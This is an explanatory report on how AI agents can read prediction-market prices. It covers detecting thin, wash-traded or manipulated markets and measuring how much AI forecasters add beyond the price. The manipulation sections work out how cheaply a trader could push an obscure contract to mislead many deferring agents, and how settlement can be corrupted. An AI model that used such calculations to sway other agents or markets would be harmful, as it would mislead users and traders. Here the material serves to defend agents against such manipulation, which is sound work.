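| Share and bond prices over decades | Campbell and Shiller on returns; Chow, Halperin and Mazlish on real rates | Low as a forecast of growth or technology. Useful mainly for ruling out extreme expectations among investors. |

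## How to recognise a thin or manipulated market

Trusting a price heavily makes sense only when many people are trading, and on most questions few are. Suppose the importer's agent finds that the tariff contract has jumped from 62 cents to 75 overnight. If the jump reflects news, the tariff is now more than 70% likely and the container should leave early. If the price jumped only because one person bought a few thousand dollars' worth of contracts while few others were trading, the tariff is no more likely than before and the importer should still wait.

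The price in a thin market may be right, but it may also be out of date, and it is cheap to manipulate. Manipulation here means trading to change the price, whether or not the trade makes money.

### What to check before using a quote

The most useful check is to calculate how much money it would take to move the price past the point where the user's decision changes. In the earlier example, the best bid is 61 cents and sellers offer 500 contracts at 63 cents, 800 at 64 and 2,000 at 66. If the next seller wants 72 cents, a trader can buy everything below that for $2,147 and then post a bid of 71 cents. This raises the midpoint to 71.5 cents, which is enough to make the importer ship the container early. If the chance of a tariff is still 62%, the 3,300 contracts are worth $2,046 on average, so the trader expects to lose only about $100 on them. An agent can do this calculation on any exchange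 that publishes its order book. It should check the book more than once, because traders can cancel standing orders at any moment.

*Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) used 173.7 million trades from 2024 and 2025 to estimate the cost of moving a price. It measured how far each price had typically moved per dollar of one-sided trading. The median cost of a five-point move was $21,773. By category, the median ranged from $6,800 for culture to $110,183 for sport, with technology at $8,144. These figures are rough because only 43% of the price series showed a measurable effect, and because they reflect the money traded during past moves, which is not quite what a manipulator would pay.

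Ibrahim and Zaki found that getting a manipulated price into the news is usually expensive. Moving a price five points costs $5,171 in the least prominent fifth of markets and $56,927 in the most prominent, but the chance that a news article quotes the price within a week also rises, from 0.55% to 6.93%. Dividing the cost by that chance gives $0.7 million to $1 million per quoted move in every fifth. They conclude that the danger lies in a few prominent markets. This is less reassuring for AI agents, because an agent looks up whichever contract matches its user's question, however obscure, so someone who wants to mislead a few dozen importers' agents only has to move the contract those agents read.

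A wide bid–ask spread or an old last trade is a quick sign that few people are trading. Polymarket's trades are on a public blockchain, so an agent can also count the accounts that hold a contract, although one person can control many accounts. A small number of influential traders is normal. According to *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026), an analysis of Polymarket's complete trading history found that 3.14% of accounts were responsible for most of the movement of prices towards the right answer. A recent price change that came almost entirely from one account is a better reason for suspicion.

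The best check is to compare the price with those on other exchanges that list the same contract. The small gaps that Gebele and Matthes found are normal, but a gap of 13 points that opened overnight means at least one of the prices is wrong.

### Why volume is a poor guide

Total trading volume is easy to find, but traders can easily inflate it with wash trades, in which nobody's position really changes. For example, one person might sell contracts from one of their accounts to another. US law prohibits wash trading. *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading* (Sirolly, Ma and colleagues, 2025) estimated that nearly 25% of Polymarket's total volume up to October 2025 looked like wash trading.

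The method gives each account a starting score for how regularly it closes the positions it opens. A high starting score alone is weak evidence of manipulation, since honest traders also close positions to take profits and cut losses. The method then repeatedly mixes each account's score with the scores of the accounts it trades with. The highest final scores go to accounts that keep closing their positions and trade mostly with others that do the same. One group of 200 accounts, all with names beginning "MAY", traded more than 116 million contracts, almost entirely with each other, and together lost $57.86.

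The share of suspicious volume varied widely over time and between markets. It peaked at nearly 60% in December 2024, fell below 5% by May 2025 and rose again to about 20% by early October. Over the whole period it was 45% in sport, 17% in elections and 3% in crypto, though it reached 95% in election markets in one week of March 2025. Sirolly and colleagues stress that these are estimates, because nobody has a list of proven wash trades to test them against. Polymarket charged no trading fees at the time, and many users expected it to reward active accounts with a new cryptocurrency, so wash trading was cheap and possibly profitable. The shares may be quite different now.

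Yash Kanoria, one of the paper's authors, told Fortune (2025) that wash trading "doesn't add liquidity or information to the market". The price of a contract with $1 million of volume may therefore be as easy to move as the price of one with $50,000. Polymarket's home page also ranked contracts by volume over the past day, so fake trades could bring a contract to the attention of people and agents looking for a busy market. Open interest, the number of contracts that traders currently hold, is harder to inflate, because two accounts that pass the same contracts back and forth add to volume without changing open interest.

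### What a push costs, and what it can earn

Hanson's automated market maker makes it possible to work out exactly what a push costs. After traders have bought Y yes contracts and N no contracts, they have paid the program b ln(e^(Y/b) + e^(N/b)) in total, apart from a constant. If someone buys only yes contracts, N stays fixed, and the cost of moving the price from p to q comes to

b ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

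The buyer loses all of that if the event doesn't happen. If it does, the buyer makes b ln(q/p). When the true probability is p, the average loss is therefore

b × [p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))].

The part in square brackets is the relative entropy of p to q, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. With b at $1,000, moving a price from 30% to 60% costs about $560. The buyer loses that $560 seven times in ten and makes $693 the other three, for an average loss of about $184.

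Smaller pushes are far cheaper. These are the figures for the tariff contract, again with b at $1,000 and a true probability of 62%:

| Price after the push | Money needed | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 67 cents | $141 | $6 |
| 72 cents | $305 | $23 |
| 82 cents | $747 | $111 |
| 92 cents | $1,558 | $347 |

Pushing a price twice as far roughly quadruples the manipulator's loss, at least for small pushes. A manipulator who only needs to move the price from 62 cents to just over 70 would lose about as much as a lunch costs.

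A manipulator's loss depends on the depth of the market, and the gain depends on how many agents act on the price. Suppose a freight company makes an extra $700 whenever an importer ships early. If one importer's agent adopts the manipulated price, the company gains $700 for an expected loss of $23. To raise that loss to $700, b would have to be about $30,000, and the market's sponsor would have to risk losing about $21,000. If 100 importers' agents adopt the same price, those figures become $3 million and $2.1 million. A market that was deep enough last year may therefore be too shallow once agents rely on it.

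The calculation assumes that nobody trades against the manipulator. A trader who knows that the true probability is 62% and sells until the price returns there makes $23 on average, exactly what the manipulator lost. If that happened every hour, holding the price at 72 cents for a day would cost the manipulator about $560. But $23, let alone $6, is a small reward for checking a tariff contract every hour.

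### How long a false price lasts

Most of the evidence that markets recover from manipulation comes from election markets. *Manipulating Political Stock Markets* (Rhode and Strumpf, 2006) describes an experiment in which one of the two researchers tried to distort the Iowa Electronic Markets during the 2000 US presidential race. He made 11 planned trades, about ten days apart, and used a digit of the previous day's Dow Jones index to choose which party to buy. The trades totalled $3,116, about 2% of the market's total volume. He traded in the evening, when few people were watching and nobody could easily rule out that he had heard some news.

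On average, the trades raised the price by about 4% within half an hour. Half of the increase was gone after two hours, and all of it within twelve. Iowa also ran two contracts on the same vote, one on the winner and one on each party's share. When the researcher traded in only one, the other hardly moved, which suggests that traders didn't mistake his trades for news. When he traded in both, as someone with inside information probably would, the effect lasted about a day.

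Rhode and Strumpf also studied real attempts at manipulation. In October 2004, a single trader's sales on the TradeSports exchange cut the price of George W. Bush's re-election from 54 to 10 within minutes. Three minutes after the selling stopped, the price was statistically indistinguishable from its earlier level. In New York's election betting between 1880 and 1944, newspapers regularly accused the parties of rigging the odds, and prices usually returned to near their old level within days. When local races are included, though, prices were still somewhat high five days after accusations against the Democrats.

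Manipulation can achieve its purpose even if the price soon recovers. The TradeSports attack cost about $20,000 and got coverage in the *Wall Street Journal*, where a full-page advertisement would have cost $200,000. An agent that checks the price in the few minutes before it recovers, and acts at once, will rely on the manipulated price.

Hanson and Oprea (2009) go further in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*, arguing that manipulators can improve prices. Their model adds a trader who wants the price to be close to some target. The other traders don't know the target, but they know its average and allow for it. If they expect someone to push the tariff contract up by 10 points, they sell enough to cancel a 10-point push. The price is then too high when the push is 15 points and too low when it is 5, but it is right on average. The manipulator's losses are other traders'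 profits, so more traders find it worthwhile to study the question. The less predictable the manipulator's target, the more informed traders stand to gain, and average accuracy can rise.

Hanson's summary in Overcoming Bias' *Rah Price Manipulators* separates the effect of having manipulators in a market from the effect of a single purchase by one of them. Their presence can improve prices on average, but each purchase still raises the price until other traders react. An agent that checks the price only once is exposed to that distortion. It can rely on other traders to correct the price only if they expect manipulation, can find out the truth without too much effort or expense, and have enough money to act on it.

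Laboratory and computer experiments suggest that a manipulator's success depends mostly on money. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) simulated a market in which a biased trader needed about 40% of all the traders' money to distort the price meaningfully. One trader could not realistically hold that much in a presidential election market, but in a market with a dozen small traders it may be a few hundred dollars.

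Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested markets of that small kind. They took 817 contracts on Manifold, the play-money site, and in each one they either pushed the price up by 5 points, pushed it down by 5 points, or did nothing, at random. Because chance decided which contracts went up, any later difference between the groups must come from the pushes. The gap started at 10 points:

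| Time since the push | Gap between the "up" and "down" groups | Share undone |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

After a week, traders had undone 33% of the push in contracts with an above-average number of traders, compared with 17% in the others. They had undone 47% in contracts that also appeared on the forecasting site Metaculus and 23% elsewhere, though that difference could be due to chance. An outside forecast probably helps because traders can check the price against it. In Rasooly and Rozzi's model, a push lasts longer the more traders adjust their own beliefs towards the price. If they all adopt the price as their belief, as deferring agents would, the push never fades.

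The stakes in Rasooly and Rozzi's experiment were small. They left out any contract that would have cost more than 200 units of Manifold's currency to move, and 200 units were worth $2 in donations to charity. For a contract near 50%, the reward for correcting a $2 push is about ten cents, so it's no surprise that many people didn't bother. They repeated the experiment with real money on 110 Manifold contracts whose currency could be exchanged for dollars, spending an average of $15.72 per contract to move prices by 4 points. The effect shrank over time, perhaps faster than in the first experiment, but was still there six days later. These contracts were also small, with an average of 14 traders at the start.

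The two sets of results are consistent because the markets differed so much in how much attention they drew and how much traders could earn by correcting a price. In a national election market, with polls to compare and a thousand people watching, an agent can expect a push to disappear within a day. In a contract with 20 traders and no outside forecast, it should expect most of a five-point push to remain a week later. Nobody has run such an experiment on today's largest markets. Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that a push there might last longer, because a very expensive trade looks informed and costs more to undo.

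### Insider trading

A trader with inside information also moves the price suddenly and without public explanation, but moves it towards the truth. In April 2026 US prosecutors charged an army master sergeant with using classified information about the American operation in Venezuela to make $409,881 from thirteen Polymarket trades. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) identifies this as the first federal indictment for insider trading on a prediction market. Tupikova (2026) reports in *Polymarket Referred Dozens of Its Own Traders to the Justice Department* that he staked about $33,000. Shortly before Iran's missile attack on Israel in October 2024, six new accounts bought "yes" for as little as 10 cents and made about $1.2 million.

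Cases like these also occur outside war. *Ballon d'Or organizer files complaint over Polymarket bets* (Halvorsen, 2026) describes 12 accounts that made about $200,000 by betting on the exact top five of football's best-known award.

The people who sold those "yes" contracts at 10 cents lost 90 cents on each. Anyone who only read the price got a better forecast for free than the public evidence supported. So insider trading helps an agent that only wants a probability, while an agent that trades risks having its order accepted by someone who knows more than it does. Over time, insider trading may also hurt those who only read the price, because ordinary traders who keep losing to insiders have reason to leave or demand wider spreads, and the market is thinner without them.

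Insiders also make markets easier to manipulate. Traders can't safely bet against every unexplained price jump because some come from insiders, so they may mistake a manipulator's trades for informed ones. This is probably why the effects of the Iowa trades lasted longer when the researcher traded like an insider.

Some contracts attract insiders more than others. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* reports that 87.5% of documented insider cases involved contracts on whether something would happen by a set date. The tariff contract is of this kind, and a few officials will know the answer before anyone else. Even so, an agent can rarely be sure at the time that insiders are trading. *ForesightFlow* (2026) describes a substantial gap between identifying informed trades afterwards and spotting them as they happen.

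### When someone corrupts the settlement

A manipulator can also leave the price alone and change what the contract pays. Even a deep market full of careful traders offers little protection against this.

Polymarket settles many of its contracts through UMA, a system in which anyone can propose an outcome by putting down a deposit. If nobody objects within a set period of two hours to two days, the proposal stands. If someone objects, holders of UMA's cryptocurrency decide the outcome in a final vote, which takes another two to four days, as *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) explains.

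In March 2025 Polymarket had a contract, with about $7 million in trading, on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. No qualifying agreement existed, but someone proposed settling the contract as "yes", others objected, and holders of the UMA token voted for "yes" anyway. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the case and explains how to profit from such a vote. Once the true outcome is clear, the losing side's contracts trade for almost nothing. Someone who buys a million of them at 1 cent each spends $10,000 and collects $1 million if the vote goes the wrong way. The main deterrent is that a scandal would reduce the value of the voters' own UMA holdings, but Liu and colleagues note that this penalty does not depend on how much there is to gain from a particular contract. Kalshi settles its contracts itself, so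 its users have to trust the company instead.

Disputes affect under 1% of the contracts that UMA has settled, according to *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (2026). Most are harmless. Liu and colleagues found that more than half arose because someone had proposed an outcome too early. But trading usually continues during a dispute, and the price then reflects how traders expect the voters to rule rather than the chance of the event itself. If the deadline has passed without a tariff and "yes" still trades at 12 cents, traders see roughly a 12% chance that the voters will wrongly settle the contract as "yes".

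The risk matters before the deadline too, mainly for long shots. If a contract has a chance e of settling the wrong way, whatever happens, then

probability of the event = (price − e) / (1 − 2e).

When e is 3%, a 62-cent price implies a probability of 63%, a negligible difference, but a 5-cent price implies 2%, less than half the apparent 5%.

Some people put pressure on the sources that settle a contract. Emanuel Fabian, a military correspondent for the *Times of Israel*, reported that an Iranian missile had hit open ground near Jerusalem on 10 March 2026. People had bet more than $14 million on whether Iran would strike Israel that day, and under the contract rule that Fabian quotes, intercepted missiles didn't count. In *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket*, Fabian (2026) describes how people who had bet on "no" threatened to kill him if he didn't change his report. One message,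 quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), gave him 90 minutes to "update the lie".

An altered report would have made the contract resolve wrongly and also misled any agent that checked the price against the news. The agent would have read the same report, found that it agreed with the price, and become more confident in both. When a contract depends on one journalist, one map or one official's web page, an agent should look for evidence from another source.

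The best-documented case of manipulated settlement involves Bitcoin. On 12 February 2026, Polymarket launched contracts on whether Bitcoin would be higher or lower after five minutes. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) found that after the launch, net buying or selling on Binance, the largest crypto exchange, jumped by about 50% in the last ten seconds before each contract closed. When the two outcomes were about equally likely, about a quarter of the resulting change in Bitcoin's price reversed within another ten seconds. A side with a 90% to 100% chance just before the close normally lost 1% of the time, but it lost 34% of the time when there was an unusually large burst of trading against it.

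Dai and colleagues identified 821 accounts that made $8.2 million from these bursts in about two months. They picked the accounts by their profits, so the total may include some traders who were just lucky. In August, Polymarket began settling the contracts on Bitcoin's average price over the final minute, so a ten-second push counted for only a sixth as much. The bursts then largely disappeared, which is stronger evidence of manipulation than the profits are. An agent should therefore have more confidence in a contract that settles on an average than in one that depends on a single instant.

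### Signs that should lower trust

| Sign | What may be wrong | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| A small sum would carry the price across the user's threshold | Anyone with an interest in the decision can change it | Don't let this price alone settle the decision |
| High volume but little open interest, or few holders | Wash trading | Ignore the volume and look at the standing orders |
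| The last trade came before the latest news | The price is old | Start from the old price and add the news |
| The price moved on one exchange only | A push, or slow traders on the other exchange | Use the exchange with more standing orders until the gap closes |
| One account caused most of the move | A push or an insider | Give the new price only part of the weight |
| An open dispute, or a single source for the outcome | A wrong settlement | Answer the question from evidence about the event itself |

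None of these signs proves manipulation, and an honest market with few traders will show several of them.

### Telling manipulation from news

If news moved the price, there should be evidence of it outside the contract. For example, if the government has decided on a tariff, there may be a timestamped leak, notice or statement, and the agent should check whether it came before the price moved. The prices of other contracts that depend on the same decision should also move, as should the share prices of companies that import the goods. Rhode and Strumpf's Iowa trades failed this test because the price of the second contract on the same vote did not change. A manipulator can move the prices of two contracts at once, but this costs more, and moving a large company's share price costs far more still.

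Waiting helps an agent spot manipulation in a busy market, where a manipulated price should recover within hours and a price based on news should hold. In a thin market, Rasooly and Rozzi's results mean that a price can hold for weeks without any news to support it. An agent that can't wait can use an average of past prices instead. If the tariff contract traded at 62 cents for 23 hours and 75 cents for the last hour, the day's average is about 62.5 cents. But the average responds just as slowly to real news.

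Often the agent will still not know which explanation is right, and then it should give both some weight. Suppose it finds no news, sees that one account did most of the buying, and puts a 60% chance on a push and a 40% chance on someone knowing something. If the old price of 62 is correct in the first case and the new price of 75 in the second, the probability of a tariff is 0.6 × 62 + 0.4 × 75, or about 67%, and the importer should hold the container. If the agent then finds that the price on a second exchange rose by the same amount at the same time, it might raise the chance of real knowledge to 80%. The probability of a tariff is then about 72%, and the importer should ship.

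## How to measure what an AI agent knows beyond the price

The importer's agent puts the chance of a tariff at 80%, and the contract trades at 62 cents. How much the 80% should count depends on whether the agent's past forecasts would have improved on the market prices at the time. Accuracy alone doesn't show this, because an agent can make accurate forecasts by copying prices.

### How copying earns a good score

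The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench is a leading test of AI forecasters. Half of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and many of its prompts include a recent price. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) ranks 130 combinations of model and prompt on the market questions from July 2024. Fourteen of the top fifteen had the price in the prompt. The top combination, which used a version of GPT-4o, had a Brier score of 0.100 (lower is better). The price alone scored 0.069, so GPT-4o would have done better by repeating the price it was given.

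If all the agents answer the same questions, subtracting the market's score from each agent's score leaves their ranking unchanged, because it takes the same number off every score. The Brier skill score divides by the market's score instead, which doesn't change the ranking either. Both measures show whether an agent beat the market, but an agent can score worse than the market and still know something that traders don't.

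Suppose 100 contracts all trade at 60 cents, and 60 of the events happen. One agent copies the price and gets a Brier score of 0.24, the same as the market's. Another agent never sees the price. It forecasts 95% for 50 of the events, of which 35 happen, and 25% for the other 50, of which 25 happen. Its Brier score is 0.29, which gives it a skill score of −0.22 relative to the market.

The copier is much more accurate, but someone who already has the price learns nothing from it. Although the other agent is wildly overconfident, someone with enough past questions could use its forecasts to separate 60-cent contracts that pay out 70% of the time from those that pay out only 50%. Forecasting 70% and 50% for those contracts would score 0.23, which beats the market.

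### Fitting a formula with and without the forecast

Added information is the improvement in accuracy when an agent's forecast is combined with the price. Measuring it takes a set of settled questions, each with a price and a forecast from the same moment. A statistician fits two formulas to them. The first is the one Le used to find calibration slopes, with only the price in it. The second adds the forecast:

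log odds of the event = a + b × log odds of the price + c × log odds of the forecast

If the forecast knows nothing beyond the price, including it will hardly improve the fit. If it does know something, the improvement per question is

added information = (log likelihood with both − log likelihood with the price alone) / number of questions,

where the log likelihood is the sum of the natural logarithms of the probabilities that the formula gave to what happened. The unit is the nat. In the example, the price alone gives −0.673 per question and the two together give −0.652, so the overconfident agent adds 0.021 nats and the copier adds none. The fitted value of c is 0.21, which means that the formula uses only about a fifth of the agent's log odds and so removes its overconfidence.

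An agent that knows a 50-cent contract has a 60% chance of paying out gains about 0.02 nats. If it knows the chance is 71%, it gains about 0.09 nats.

When an agent's forecasts stay close to prices, c is an unreliable measure of the agent's value, because many pairs of b and c fit almost equally well and c can vary widely from one sample to the next. Vaticinus Research split the ForecastBench questions into random halves and ranked the models by c in each. The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.22, compared with 0.87 for rankings by Brier score. Added information was no more stable for individual models, with a correlation of 0.09, so measuring it reliably requires either many questions or a whole group of models.

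The measurement is also biased upward, because adding a second number to the formula never worsens the fit on the questions used for fitting, even if the number is random noise. With N questions, noise improves the fit by 1/(2N) nats on average. For 50 questions that is 0.01 nats, half of what the useful agent in the example really adds. An analyst can subtract this amount or, better, fit the formulas on half of the questions and score them on the other half.

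Because b can take any value, an agent gets no credit for stretching every price away from 50%. It can still get credit for knowing that political prices need more stretching than sports prices. That adjustment does improve on the price, but it comes from knowledge of prices in general rather than of any particular event.

An agent's owner needs about 44 settled questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.09 nats at the usual 5% significance level. A gain of 0.02 nats takes about 200 questions, and a gain of 0.001 nats takes nearly 4,000. These figures assume the questions are independent, so five forecasts on one contract count for much less than five independent questions.

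### When hidden prices are easiest to beat

*TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) tested ten AI models on 150 Kalshi contracts at five points in each contract's life, without showing them the price. At each point, each model forecast once with web search and once without, for a total of 15,000 forecasts. The search tool returned only pages dated before the forecast. The contracts had a median volume of $35,000, which is typical of what an agent finds for an ordinary question.

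These are the skill scores with search for some of the models:

| Share of the contract's life gone | 1% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +0.167 | +0.059 | −0.136 | −0.165 | −0.829 |
| Kimi-k2.5 | +0.118 | −0.022 | −0.311 | −0.579 | −0.942 |
| GPT-5.2 | +0.085 | −0.095 | −0.344 | −0.595 | −0.960 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.084 | −0.250 | −0.373 | −0.510 | −0.734 |
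| Qwen3-235B | −0.132 | −0.401 | −0.955 | −1.018 | −1.334 |

Four of the ten models beat the price just after a contract opened, and none did just before it closed. Early on, few people have traded, so a model with access to the news can have information that the price doesn't yet reflect. By the end, traders have had weeks to find the same news.

The late scores look worse than they are, though. A skill score of −0.829 means Claude's Brier score was 1.83 times the market's. Near the close, the market is usually almost certain and almost always right, so its Brier score is small. If the market's score were 0.030, Claude's would be 0.055, a gap that would look modest midway through a contract's life.

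Claude did best when the market was most uncertain, with a skill score of +0.301 on contracts priced between 40 and 60 cents. Lee and colleagues also looked at the 68 cases in that range where Claude's estimate differed from the price by more than 20 points. The outcome favored Claude's side in 80.9% of them, compared with the roughly half expected for an agent with no information.

On near-certain contracts, priced below 10 cents or above 90, Claude disagreed with the market by more than 20 points 81 times. Each time, it gave the unlikely outcome a much higher chance than the market did, and that outcome happened in only 19.8% of cases. Claude's Brier score on these contracts was 72% worse than the market's. Its disagreements still seem to have carried useful information, because the market had given these outcomes less than a 10% chance and they happened at least about twice as often as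 that. Someone who gave the unlikely outcome a 20% chance every time would have beaten both Claude and the market.

So Claude seems to have noticed correctly that these contracts were less certain than traders thought, but greatly exaggerated how uncertain they were. The evidence is thin, since 19.8% of 81 is only 16 wins, and some of them probably come from the same contract at different dates. It is also easy to pick 20% in hindsight. But an agent's owner who looked only at the skill score would have discarded this information.

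Results also varied by subject. Claude beat the market in sport (+0.294) and economic data (+0.163), while all ten models lost to it in politics and financial markets. Search raised every model's overall score but lowered seven of the ten models' scores in politics. GPT-5.2 nearly matched the market in politics without search (−0.005) but fell to −0.484 with it. With 30 contracts per subject and no confidence intervals, these differences could easily change in another sample.

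Lee and colleagues checked whether the models and the market made large errors on the same questions, though they did not fit the two formulas. The correlations were modest, from 0.19 to 0.41, so a model could add information to the price, but they don't prove that it will. Intellect-3 had the lowest correlation and one of the worst overall scores, so its errors differed from the market's mostly because it made more of them.

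### Bridgewater's forecaster

The clearest case of an AI system that forecasts less accurately than the market but still improves the market's forecast comes from the hedge fund Bridgewater. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) describe the system in *AIA Forecaster*. Bridgewater employs them and built the system, and it has an interest in the result because it makes its money from investing. Ten agents each search the news and make a forecast. A supervisor agent looks for points where they disagree and runs further searches to settle them. It replaces the average of the ten forecasts with its own only if it is highly confident. Because language models tend to hedge, the last step multiplies the log odds by √3, which turns 60% into 67%.

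Bridgewater's team tested the system on 322 contracts that settled in April and May 2025, using five dates for each, for a total of 1,610 questions. The contracts covered politics, economics and technology, and each had a trading volume of at least 5,000 contracts and at least a week of trading. The system scored 0.126 and the market 0.111. The weighted average of the two that best fitted the outcomes gave the system a weight of 0.33 and the price 0.67, and it scored 0.106, better than either alone. With those weights, an 80% forecast and a 62-cent price combine to 68%.

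The 95% interval for the system's weight runs from 0.12 to 0.47. It excludes zero, though the 1,610 questions concern only 322 contracts.

A bigger doubt is whether the weight measures what the agent knows beyond the price. Bridgewater required the weights to add up to one and did not correct the price first. If political prices are too close to 50%, as Le found on Kalshi, an agent that knew nothing about the events could get nearly all of the weight by moving each price away from 50% by the right amount. In the formulas with a free slope, the same agent would add nothing. Bridgewater's system moves its forecasts away from 50% as its last step, so some of its gain may come from this. Le put the miscalibration of Kalshi's political prices at 0.024, about five times the 0.005 by which Bridgewater's system improved on the market's score, so it is large enough for this to be possible. Refitting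 the same data with a free slope would show whether the system adds anything beyond this correction.

Tests on past events can also leak the answer. A search limited to pages from before May may return one that its publisher updated in June. Alur and colleagues estimated that 1.65% of their search results contained later information, and found that removing the suspect results barely changed the system's ForecastBench score. They also ran it on live contracts in August 2025, where leaks are impossible. On the 64 that soon closed, it scored 0.100 and the market scored 0.111, but the sample was too small to show which was better. Without search, it scored 0.361, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always answering 50%.

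### What a pure copier scores on ForecastBench

Each round of ForecastBench has 250 market questions, each supplied with a market price that is ten days old by the time forecasts are due. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates the score an entry would get by submitting those prices unchanged. (Dominus is a pseudonym, so readers can't check for a commercial interest.) ForecastBench scores forecasts on an index where 100 is perfect and always answering 50% earns 50. Its organisers ran their own models on the same questions with and without the price. The median score was 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9, so the models that were given it lost almost three points by changing it.

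Dominus also compared 527 entries with the market and found that 442 did significantly worse. The test used the benchmark's own reference price from the day the forecasts were due, which is ten days newer than the price in the prompt, although the post describes it as the price the entries had seen. Over 3,175 questions, the older price had a Brier score of 0.0843 and the newer one 0.0767, so an entry that copied the price in its prompt would also have lost to the market, by 0.0076 on average. Comparing the entries with the older price is fairer, and 204 of the 273 entries on the public leaderboard scored no better than copying it would have.

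Two of the 527 entries beat the newer price by the usual statistical test. One came from the company Cassi AI, and the other was the median forecast of a group of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. But Dominus counted 90 entries whose true score could plausibly equal the market's, and about two of those should pass the test by chance. After correction for the number of tests, no entry beat the market.

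That correction is a little too strict for the two that came closest, Cassi and the superforecasters. Other people had already singled them out in public before Dominus ran the numbers, so they were not simply the best of a large batch. Taken separately, their p-values are 0.004 and 0.017, which is fairly good evidence that both did better than the price.

The other entries were less accurate than the market, but they may still have contained useful information. Bridgewater's system was also less accurate than the market on its main test.

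### An estimate close to zero

Vaticinus Research fitted the two formulas to 370,972 forecasts from 25 rounds of ForecastBench, between July 2024 and May 2026. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 to the GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 families. On average, they added 0.0046 nats of information to the price, or only 0.0012 after correcting for small-sample bias. The corrected figure is about as much as you gain from knowing that a contract priced at 50 cents has a 52.4% chance of paying out. Newer models added no more than older ones. Vaticinus Research develops forecasting systems, so it may benefit if people think ordinary models are poor at forecasting.

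Measured the same way, human forecasters added much more information than the models. In the one round with human forecasts, 23 superforecasters added an average of 0.091 nats each, about 75 times as much as the models. On the 56 questions that both groups answered, the superforecasters added 0.084 nats and the models −0.003. With so few questions, the size of the gap is very uncertain (95% interval 0.004 to 0.177), but the result shows that it was possible to add information to these prices.

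Vaticinus Research also compared 46 pairs of model and prompt that differed only in whether the prompt included the price. With the price, forecasts moved about eight points closer to it and Brier scores improved by 0.033, but added information stayed close to zero. One would expect these results from models that copied the price and had little to add.

### Why Bridgewater found more

Search is the most likely reason. Most of the models in the Vaticinus estimate answered from memory, perhaps with a few news articles, while Bridgewater's agents chose their own searches and followed up on what they found. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave six models 3,000 Polymarket questions with no search and no price. On the later questions, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, only somewhat better than the 0.216 they would have scored by always forecasting the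 base rate. Without search, a model has almost no information about the past week, which traders have followed closely.

Vaticinus Research found that systems entered by outside teams, many with search and other tools, added more information, 0.0040 nats on average. But nearly all of the advantage came from a single round, and some of the systems could search the live web, so they may have seen later news.

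The questions also differed. About half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within five cents of zero or a dollar, which leaves a forecaster little to add. Bridgewater chose harder questions, on which the market's Brier score was 0.111, compared with about 0.077 on ForecastBench. Dominus found that entries came closest to the market, on average, where the price was near 50%, which fits the TimeSeek results.

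The age of the price also affects the comparison, because an old price is easier to improve on. On ForecastBench, being ten days old worsened the price's Brier score by 0.0076, which is more than Bridgewater's system improved a fresh price. This probably helps to explain why the system did so much better on ForecastBench. On 76 market questions there, it scored 0.075 against the price's 0.097, and the best combination of the two gave the system a weight of 0.87. The price still contributed to the system's forecasts, because it was in the prompt, and without it the system scored 0.085. The ordinary models added little, even though an old price should have been easier to improve on, because they had no fresh news.

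Finally, Bridgewater measured one carefully built system, while Vaticinus Research averaged over 342 combinations of model and prompt, good and bad. A few of those agents could add a fair amount even though the average is near zero. The importer's agent, which searches and holds a private email from a supplier, is more like Bridgewater's system than like GPT-4o answering from memory. But neither estimate was made with an agent like it, so it still needs its own track record.

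### Have AI forecasters caught up with the best people?

Superforecasters added a lot of information to the price, so an AI that matched them might do the same. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had probably matched them. The best system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

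Parity here means that a statistical test found no significant difference in accuracy between each AI system and the superforecasters. The p-values for equal accuracy were 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. A test can miss a real difference when it has too little data, and the superforecasters' record contains only 57 settled market questions. The superforecasters made all their forecasts in July 2024 and the AI systems answered later questions, so the institute has to adjust for how hard each set was. It acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable with time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

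Dominus points out that even the superforecasters' published score fell from 80.3 to 75.6 between April and August 2026, although none of their forecasts had changed. The score depends on how difficult the whole pool of questions is, and the pool had become harder. Comparing an AI's score from one month with a human score from another is therefore a mistake.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) disputes the claim of parity. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the question, but several of its points are good. The superforecasters in 2024 worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Normally they discuss questions in teams, which tends to make them more accurate. Some of the "market questions" are also less demanding than the name suggests. For example, answering whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record mostly requires looking up climate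 data.

Good Judgment's strongest objection is that the models may copy the market price. In earlier ForecastBench results, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts, and nobody has established how much the current leaders copy. But the superforecasters also had the price, and some of them used it. Dominus quotes one rationale that reads, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." The fair test for both the models and the superforecasters is how much they improved on the price.

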